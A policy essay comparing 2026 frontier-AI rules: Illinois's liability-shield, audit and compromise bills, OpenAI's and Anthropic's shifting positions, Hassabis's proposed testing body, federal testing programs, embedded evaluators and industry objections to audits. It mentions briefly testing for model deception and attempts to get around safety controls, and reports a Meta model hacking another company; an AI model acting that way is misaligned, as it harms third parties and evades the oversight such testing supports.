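In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February. The bill would have limited developers' *liability*, their legal responsibility for harm. It covered disasters in which a model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

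Victims of such a disaster could not have held the developer liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on the model at release. A developer with a suitable protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to the European rules or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency, the two routes Lehane had recommended to Newsom.

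The bill did not require an audit. A protocol had to describe "whether and how" the developer would use outsiders to assess risks, so Larkfield could have written that it would not use them. Publishing a protocol was also optional, though a developer that did not publish one would have lost the protection.

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have reported any violations of the plan and any promises too vague to check, and said whether the developer's redactions were reasonable. The attorney general could have read the full report. The bill would also have barred large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic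 risk.

A separate part of SB 3261 dealt with children who use chatbots. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that this part would have made developers liable if a model harmed a child. The bill's text is narrower. It requires companies to plan for such harm and report it, and lets the state seek penalties for violations.

### Why a liability shield and an audit duty are different bargains

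Both bills would have led developers to publish safety plans, but they are less alike than that suggests. Suppose Larkfield publishes its virology test, performs it as promised, and releases the model. A user then makes a pathogen with the model's help and seriously injures 300 people.

Under SB 3444, the victims would have had to show that Larkfield acted intentionally or recklessly. A better company might have designed a better test, but failing to do so is ordinary carelessness, and the bill would have protected Larkfield from a claim based on that alone. Under SB 3261, an auditor might have confirmed before the disaster that Larkfield followed its plan. The victims could still have sued and argued that the plan itself was careless.

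Under a liability shield, victims give up possible compensation and the public gets some disclosure in return, whereas an audit duty makes the developer pay for an inspection and gives it no immunity. A compliance audit gives Larkfield a reason to follow its plan, even if the plan is weak, but the prospect of paying 300 victims gives it a reason to improve the plan. SB 3444 would have weakened that second incentive in the disasters where compensation would cost most.

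Two law professors criticized the shield on similar grounds. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that courts usually hold companies responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault, so a test of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez described the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

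OpenAI's April defense of a state bill limiting AI liability did not mention liability. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for OpenAI, warned about inconsistent state requirements and asked for a federal framework.

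In May Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. Niedermeyer's explanation, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), was that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement. This is hard to reconcile with the bill, in which the safety protocol mattered only because it earned the developer protection from lawsuits. Anyone who supported the bill was therefore supporting the shield, whether or not they mentioned it. OpenAI has kept to its new position since then. In the June blueprint it wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors", though that wording would still permit narrower ones.

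### How both companies came to support SB 315

Illinois senators had meanwhile negotiated a compromise with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Digital Policy Alert records that they put it into SB 315, previously an unrelated bill about predatory lending. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the compromise, had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that included child protection. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, Moore (2026) reports her saying that she changed course because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, but does not report whose red lines they were.

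| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company support | OpenAI, which disavowed the liability shield in May 2026 | Anthropic | Both |
| Published safety plan | A condition of the shield | A duty | A duty |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
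| Effect on lawsuits | Shields developers unless they acted intentionally or recklessly | None stated | Creates no new civil liability |

The compromise kept the audit but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the duties concerning children. It was stricter than SB 3261 about reporting incidents. According to Schweikert, an amendment also clarified that SB 315 created no civil liability. The act therefore gives victims no new grounds to sue, whereas the shield in SB 3444 would have taken away grounds they might already have.

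The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. The next day SB 3444 went back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the legislature's record of *SB3444* (2026). The General Assembly gave SB 315 final approval on 29 May.

OpenAI's support for the audit surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy California and New York by leaving the audit out. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier conduct had looked "reactive and haphazard", and that its conduct in Illinois looked more like a "deliberate reset".

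### The call for mandatory rules in September

Altman told reporters in Washington on 29 July that he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). OpenAI went further in the statement of 9 September. Lehane, who had asked for a voluntary partnership eighteen months earlier, now called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

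His explanation was that the technology had changed, and that AI agents could now do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. He did not think AI was yet improving itself without human direction, but he saw the progress as a sign of where the technology was heading. He also endorsed four California bills, two of them about the organizations and auditors that would check AI developers. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four.

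Six days later Lehane told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that OpenAI supported the part of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as support for "parts of" the bill. The June blueprint had already proposed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, so the new step in September was to support one in a bill before Congress. CBS, however, calls it the first time that OpenAI had backed such a mandate.

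### Whether asking for a federal law means delay

A company that wanted to avoid regulation could safely demand a federal law if it expected Congress never to pass one. Lehane himself described the state campaign as a response to deadlock in Washington. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that lawmakers still had no agreed approach, although OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

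OpenAI replies that it backs state laws in the meantime. Lehane listed SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the audit provisions in Massachusetts, as well as the four California bills. The reply has been convincing for compliance audits, at least since May 2026. The Illinois audit requirement will bind OpenAI from 2028 even if Congress does nothing, and OpenAI helped to pass it when it could have argued for a law without an audit.

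The reply is less convincing for the checks that OpenAI would rather leave to the federal government. None of the three state laws requires an outsider to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, or government experts to test a model before release. If Congress remains deadlocked, developers can continue to accept or refuse such checks.

A federal law could also cause delay after it passed. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supports preempting state laws on the same risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". It does not specify whether the framework must be operating or only enacted, and the time between the two could be years. OpenAI's own blueprint would postpone mandatory testing until CAISI had enough expertise and staff, and CAISI would first need permanent legal status, more money and access to classified computers. The Institute for Security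 and Technology warns that Congress could displace the state laws immediately, before the federal system could function. Illinois might then lose its audit before a federal replacement was ready. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal equivalent was operating, but OpenAI has not proposed that condition.

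## The case for voluntary testing and a standards body: Google DeepMind and the White House

Testing can begin without Congress if developers agree to it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit their most capable models to a new standards body. Submission would be voluntary at first, but later models would have to pass the body's tests before release in the United States. The White House had ordered its own voluntary testing program in June, but it has shown no sign of wanting to make testing mandatory.

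### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis bases his case on uncertainty. He says nobody knows how AI will develop, experts disagree, and companies are racing each other to build systems they don't fully understand. Like Amodei, he regards cyberattacks as a present danger and thinks biological threats may soon follow. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and wanted regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace with the technology.

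The standards body would first decide which models to test. State laws use computing power to identify frontier models, but Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update as AI improved. This would cover dangerous models that were cheap to train and exempt start-ups and universities whose models scored below the threshold. The rules could apply to foreign models and to open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

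Developers would share each qualifying model up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety controls. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would consult developers about the tests at first, but Hassabis wants it eventually to write secret ones so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

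Once the testing method had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before being deployed in the US market. This requirement would be stricter than OpenAI's June blueprint, which lets a developer release a model against the government's advice. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He expects testing to become compulsory quickly, but doesn't specify who would decide that the method was ready or what would count as a pass.

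People with no stake in Larkfield's virology quiz would evaluate its model. They might well find the practical help that the quiz failed to measure. They would be less likely to learn that Larkfield had skipped its own test in the spring, because Hassabis does not propose a compliance audit and would only encourage developers to follow good practice in areas such as internal security and staff vetting. The review would also not cover a model that Larkfield used privately and never released.

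### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

Hassabis's model for the standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates US brokers. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Member fees fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

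Hassabis would keep the industry funding and the federal supervision. He wants developers to provide most of the money because the body would need to compete with AI companies for staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

Unlike FINRA, the standards body he proposes would be voluntary at first. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine its members or expel them, and an expelled firm loses its business. A developer that left a voluntary standards body would lose some prestige. FINRA also collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can punish one without worrying about its budget. An AI standards body might depend on five or six companies, and losing one could cost it much of its income.

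Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those in the industry who praised the idea, according to Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis said that his talks with the administration were going well and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August and became its chairman, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

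In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they were now planning to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

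That is a large difference from FINRA, whose rules the SEC can reject if they are too easy on brokers. If the standards authority adopted an easy test, only its own board could object, so the test's rigor would depend heavily on who chose the board. A private body also could not keep a model off the US market, which was the purpose of Hassabis's compulsory stage.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

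President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order deals mostly with defending computer systems. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

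The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners would get the model early to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power networks, before attackers had anything as good.

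Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the draft, companies would have shared their models between 14 and 90 days before release. Trump worried that the draft could "get in the way" of competition with China, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Under a clause in the signed order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing them. Hassabis's compulsory stage would therefore need another legal basis, most likely an act of Congress.

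The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but has kept the contents private. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the White House later declined to hand over the main ones (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release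 Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. The reasons for keeping the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and access secret are less clear. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics also fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

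### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has separate voluntary agreements with developers that cover more kinds of danger than the executive order, whose process measures only cyber abilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's pre-release tests include biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. If Larkfield's model were good at virology but poor at hacking, the order might not cover it, and the government would be more likely to find the problem through a CAISI agreement.

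The center had been testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models informally since early in the Trump administration, according to Johnson, a CyberScoop reporter. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews in May 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June the White House was pressing Meta to sign as well. That July, Hess (2026) listed whether the federal reviews were truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. A company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill over chips and exports, may find it hard to refuse a White House request.

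CAISI's position has become less settled since then. Its director left in July after three months. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The center is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

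The public also learns less from the center than it could. In June the White House, citing national security, told the center to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). The restriction doesn't seem to have covered everything, since the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, announces an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. According to the same page, the center also has the job of resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so the office that looks for faults in US models also promotes the companies' interests abroad.

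The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the classified tests.

### Why start with voluntary tests?

One reason is that tests may need to change quickly. Hassabis would revise them perhaps every three months and drop any that had become too easy. If a statute had prescribed Larkfield's 200 questions, the legislature would have to amend the statute before a better test could replace them. This is a good argument against writing tests into law, but a weaker one against making participation compulsory, because a law can require developers to submit to testing and let experts choose the tests. Anthropic's June framework would work roughly this way.

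Cooperation may also give testers better access. A company that expects a penalty has reason to let its lawyers decide what an inspector sees, and the Illinois act leaves them room to dispute which materials an auditor needs. If the company has invited the evaluators itself, it can show them unfinished work with less fear that a careless remark will end up in a lawsuit.

The best argument for this route, though, is that mistakes do less damage during a trial period. Suppose a new test wrongly flags Larkfield's model as dangerous. In a voluntary program, the two sides argue about the result, and the testers may discover the fault in their method. If the law requires a pass, Larkfield cannot launch the model and probably goes to court. Testers could also use the trial period to find out how often two teams reach the same verdict on one model, which anyone setting a legal pass mark would need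 to know. But legislators can learn from a trial only if they see the results, and the secrecy of the White House program makes that difficult.

### What evaluators have gained inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence that willing companies grant deep access comes from two private arrangements made in autumn 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

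OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

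| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, with employee-like access for six people | Agreed with each organization | Whether the developer complies with the act, including its own safety framework |
| Who publishes | METR | The assessors | The developer |
| Developer's control over the text | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information; may request delays | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
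| Can the developer stop the checks? | Yes, as far as the law is concerned | Yes, as far as the law is concerned | No, though it can change auditors |

Both voluntary arrangements are stronger than the Illinois mandate on publication, because the outside evaluators write for the public themselves. OpenAI has brought in more organizations, with different specialties. Anthropic seems to have given METR more freedom, since an evaluator with an agreed scope may be unable to investigate something worrying outside it. OpenAI's requests for delay could also matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful three months after its release.

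Access of this kind can change an outsider's opinion. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, and examples missing from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is less apt when it comes to ending the arrangement. A bank can't remove its examiners, who have a legal right to be there, whereas METR works at Anthropic because the company agreed to have it.

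### The European code of practice

The European Union has combined a voluntary code with a legal duty. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. Anthropic proposed the same figure for the United States. A company can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, or it can refuse to sign the code and show compliance another way.

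The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Both exceptions are sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could try to stretch them.

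Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for breaching these duties. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to loosen the AI Act would mainly have delayed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and would have left these duties in place.

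The European system keeps part of the flexibility that Hassabis wants, since the Commission can revise a code more easily than the EU can amend a law. It also removes much of the benefit of refusing to sign. If Larkfield refused, it would still have to convince the Commission that its virology quiz was an adequate evaluation.

### Can the tested company set the terms?

The main objection to voluntary testing is that the company being tested decides how much the testers see and can stop the test if it dislikes where the testing is heading. It could also limit testing without stopping it, by narrowing the scope when it renews an agreement or by taking longer over redactions. Evaluators who hope to be invited back would have some reason to word their findings cautiously.

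Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that the mandates have a similar weakness, since developers in Illinois choose their own auditors. Public attention also restrains companies that volunteer. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, customers, employees and legislators would want to know why, and legislators might respond with the mandate the company had hoped to shape.

This reply is fairly convincing for companies that have already let evaluators in. It is much weaker for a company that never invites them, because that company has no agreement to break and no report to explain away. Such a company may have the weakest safeguards, and it can take customers from competitors that wait 30 days for a review.

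Hassabis deals with this problem by making the tests compulsory later. The loss of federal oversight from the companies' September plan therefore matters a great deal, because without a government that can require a pass, the standards body would always have to rely on persuasion. Google's record also gives some reason for doubt, since it disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts proposal for compulsory outside assessments. The companies could answer part of the objection now by publishing which results would persuade them to accept compulsory tests, and a date for judging whether the trial had produced them.

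## The case against audit mandates: Meta, investors and trade groups

In June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its most capable models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement soon, Hale reported. The company has also opposed state safety laws, both directly and through trade groups that technology companies fund. Trade groups have made most of the detailed arguments against mandatory audits.

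### Opposition to audits and opposition to state laws

Some opponents object to audits in particular, while others object to any state law on frontier models. When the Illinois bill, SB 315, reached Governor Pritzker, NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked him to veto it or, if he saw merit in the rest, to strike only the audit clause. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) also asked for a veto but criticized only the bill's audit requirement. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) had broader complaints.

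The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) raised five objections to California's SB 53, including one to its audit requirement. A year later, BSA (2026) opposed SB 813, under which California would register *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. The bill would not have required developers to hire one.

| Opponent | Bill and date | On audits | On other matters |
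|---|---|---|---|
| Business Software Alliance | SB 53, 21 August 2025 | Premature, even with a start in 2030 | Wanted rules for high-risk uses; found key terms too vague |
| Consumer Technology Association | SB 315, 22 May 2026 | Too few auditors, no agreed standards | Wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York |
| NetChoice | SB 315, 2 June 2026 | No method, standards or certified auditors | No specific objection, but preferred a full veto |
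| CCIA | SB 315, 5 June 2026 | Study whether they are feasible first | No objection |
| Business Software Alliance | SB 813, 25 August 2026 | Premature to register auditors, even for voluntary audits | Wanted companies to assess high-risk uses themselves |

Removing the audit requirement from SB 1047 would not have satisfied two coalitions that opposed the bill in 2024, because their objections were broader. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and its allies wrote on 8 May that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies objected on 6 September to "unrealistic guarantees", to liability "regardless of culpability" and to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

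Chamber of Progress (2024), another technology trade group, wrote on 11 March that SB 1047 would "limit competition and slow innovation". It also opposed SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of 11 September 2025 still listed the group as an opponent after legislators had removed the audit clause, so the group objected to more than audits, unless the list was out of date.

By mid-June 2026, industry groups had also opposed a bipartisan draft bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

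### What the companies themselves have said

A trade group's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. NetChoice says in a footnote that its views are not necessarily those of its members. Chamber of Progress says in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

OpenAI's view is now almost the opposite of that of BSA, a trade group to which both it and Microsoft belong. BSA's position on 25 August 2026 was that it was too early even to register auditors. Within three weeks, OpenAI had backed two California bills about auditors and similar bodies. It had also backed a federal audit mandate by then, CBS News reported.

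Meta's statements on AI regulation have been mixed, despite its reputation as an opponent. In a June 2024 letter about SB 1047, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, records that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025 through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA. But when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September, a Meta spokesperson called the law, which requires disclosure but not audits, "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

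Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, has nevertheless said that AI regulation "should happen at the federal level" (Axios' *Inside the AI race*), and the company has created four political committees to fight state rules, according to Platformer. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed an alternative to outside audits, in which the company's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing a model (Axios' *Zuckerberg*, 2026). The staff who want to launch a model would no longer control the criteria, but the public would not learn from this whether they had followed them, which is what a compliance audit checks. Zuckerberg made the proposal days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

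The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August 2024 that SB 1047 would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken the country's lead in AI. In 2026, Chamber of Progress, which lists Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, wrote to oppose SB 315 (WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

The Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act or preemption up to November 2025. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported SB 1047 in 2024, although it included a yearly audit. When Illinois passed its bill in May 2026, xAI, Google and Meta did not immediately answer questions from NBC News (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*).

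Microsoft and xAI signed the voluntary agreements announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the European code. A company can sign either and still oppose an American audit mandate, so these signatures are weak evidence of the companies' views on a mandate.

### Would an auditor be certifying guesswork?

An audit is most useful when two competent auditors would reach much the same verdict on the same company. Financial auditors often can because they share detailed rules, but NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators on 26 May that frontier AI has no equivalent. Nobody has agreed on a method or on what an audit should assess, and no organization certifies the auditors. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but NetChoice says that none exist for frontier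 model safety. The result, which NetChoice called "theater", would be a developer paying someone to apply improvised criteria and a public that might take a clean report as proof that a model was safe.

Some people outside the industry share the underlying worry. In 2024, Democrats on the House Science Committee described the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 as "significantly underdeveloped". In Illinois, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in the original audit clause to stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor, according to Schweikert. Legislators then specified who could conduct the audits. TechNet, another trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

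This argument is much stronger against an adequacy assessment, which needs a standard for tests like Larkfield's virology quiz, than against a compliance audit, which mostly needs dated records. SB 1047 would have made auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, so Meta had a good point in 2024.

NetChoice used a similar argument in 2026 against a narrower audit. It asked in testimony how an auditor could identify an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" or measure a child's emotional distress. NetChoice left the passage out of its veto request a week later, and the enacted law covers neither subject.

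Illinois auditors will still need to use some judgment. If Larkfield skipped its quiz for a minor update, one auditor might report a material deviation and another might not. Audits could also give false reassurance, because readers could mistake a pass for a judgment of the model itself, and this danger grows as the audit gets narrower. An auditor could reduce it by stating prominently that nobody had judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

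CCIA proposed studying the problem before imposing a duty. It recommended following Virginia, where legislators told a state department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license assessors. A study might expose problems before any developer faced a penalty. However, firms have little reason to train auditors until developers have to buy audits, and the Illinois act gives them about eighteen months to prepare. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also cites the 2028 start date in response to the trade groups.

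More time might not have won over every opponent. BSA complained in 2025 that companies had few established ways to choose a competent auditor, though SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030. SB 813 would have started to address that problem, but BSA opposed it too. It said that the bill set few minimum qualifications and that standards should come from international bodies rather than California. One international committee has already published more than 20 AI standards. BSA's preference for international standards is reasonable, but it did not say which ones would have to exist before it would accept a mandate.

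### Should the law regulate uses instead of models?

BSA's broader objection is that a model's danger depends on how it is used, since the same model can help run a power network or write a recipe. The company using the model often understands that use better than the developer does. A business that screens job applicants, for example, knows what data it feeds the model and who might miss out on a job because of a mistake. BSA would require companies that build or use AI for such high-risk purposes to run risk-management programs and write *impact assessments*, internal studies of how a system might cause harm.

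This is a sensible way to regulate hiring or lending, but it works badly for the disasters that frontier laws cover, because a person who wants to make a pathogen will not comply with a rule requiring an impact assessment. Larkfield can test its model for that danger and add a filter before anyone uses it. A model can also do damage while its developer is still using it privately, when there is no outside business to regulate.

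The Consumer Technology Association objected more narrowly that SB 315 imposes the same duties on models with little risk as on those with a foreseeable catastrophic risk. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, so the law will probably cover some fairly harmless models. Their developers would have less to report but would still have to pay for the audit.

### Trade secrets and security

To check a developer's claims, an auditor may need to read confidential test results, handle users' personal data or work with the model itself, and BSA warned that each creates a risk. Suppose Larkfield keeps a list of the requests that still get past its filter. The list would help an auditor, but a rival could use it to learn how the filter works, and an attacker could use the same requests to get past it. BSA also feared that a published safety plan could become "a roadmap for bad actors".

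SB 53's audit clause gave this objection some force. It would have required the auditor to send the state a summary of the results, and BSA found no trade secret protections in the clause. Illinois legislators addressed the problem with redaction rights and limits on copying. The developer keeps the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

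These protections control what the public sees, but the auditor still knows what it has learned, and with so few qualified auditors, one firm might inspect several competitors. The risk seems manageable, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which have as many secrets to lose as anyone, have chosen to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They picked evaluators they trusted, and a developer in Illinois will also pick its auditor. The bigger problem may be that readers of the report can't easily tell whether a blacked-out paragraph protects a secret or hides something embarrassing.

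### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A law that held the developer responsible for everything strangers later did with those copies would be close to a ban on releasing weights. Start-ups would then lose models they cannot afford to train themselves. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics of SB 1047 raised this concern about Meta's releases.

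The concern extended beyond large companies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open-source software and models, asked Wiener on 8 August 2024 to improve SB 1047 to avoid harming the open-source community. Wiener insisted that his bill did not ban open models. In 2026 the Consumer Technology Association objected that SB 315 left unclear who was liable when someone altered a model.

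Meta returned to this cause in August 2026, when it released a group of downloadable models and announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg urged Washington to remove "the hurdles" facing American open models so that they could beat Chinese ones. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with the models, Zuckerberg framed the choice as one between a few institutions controlling superintelligence and everyone being able to use it.

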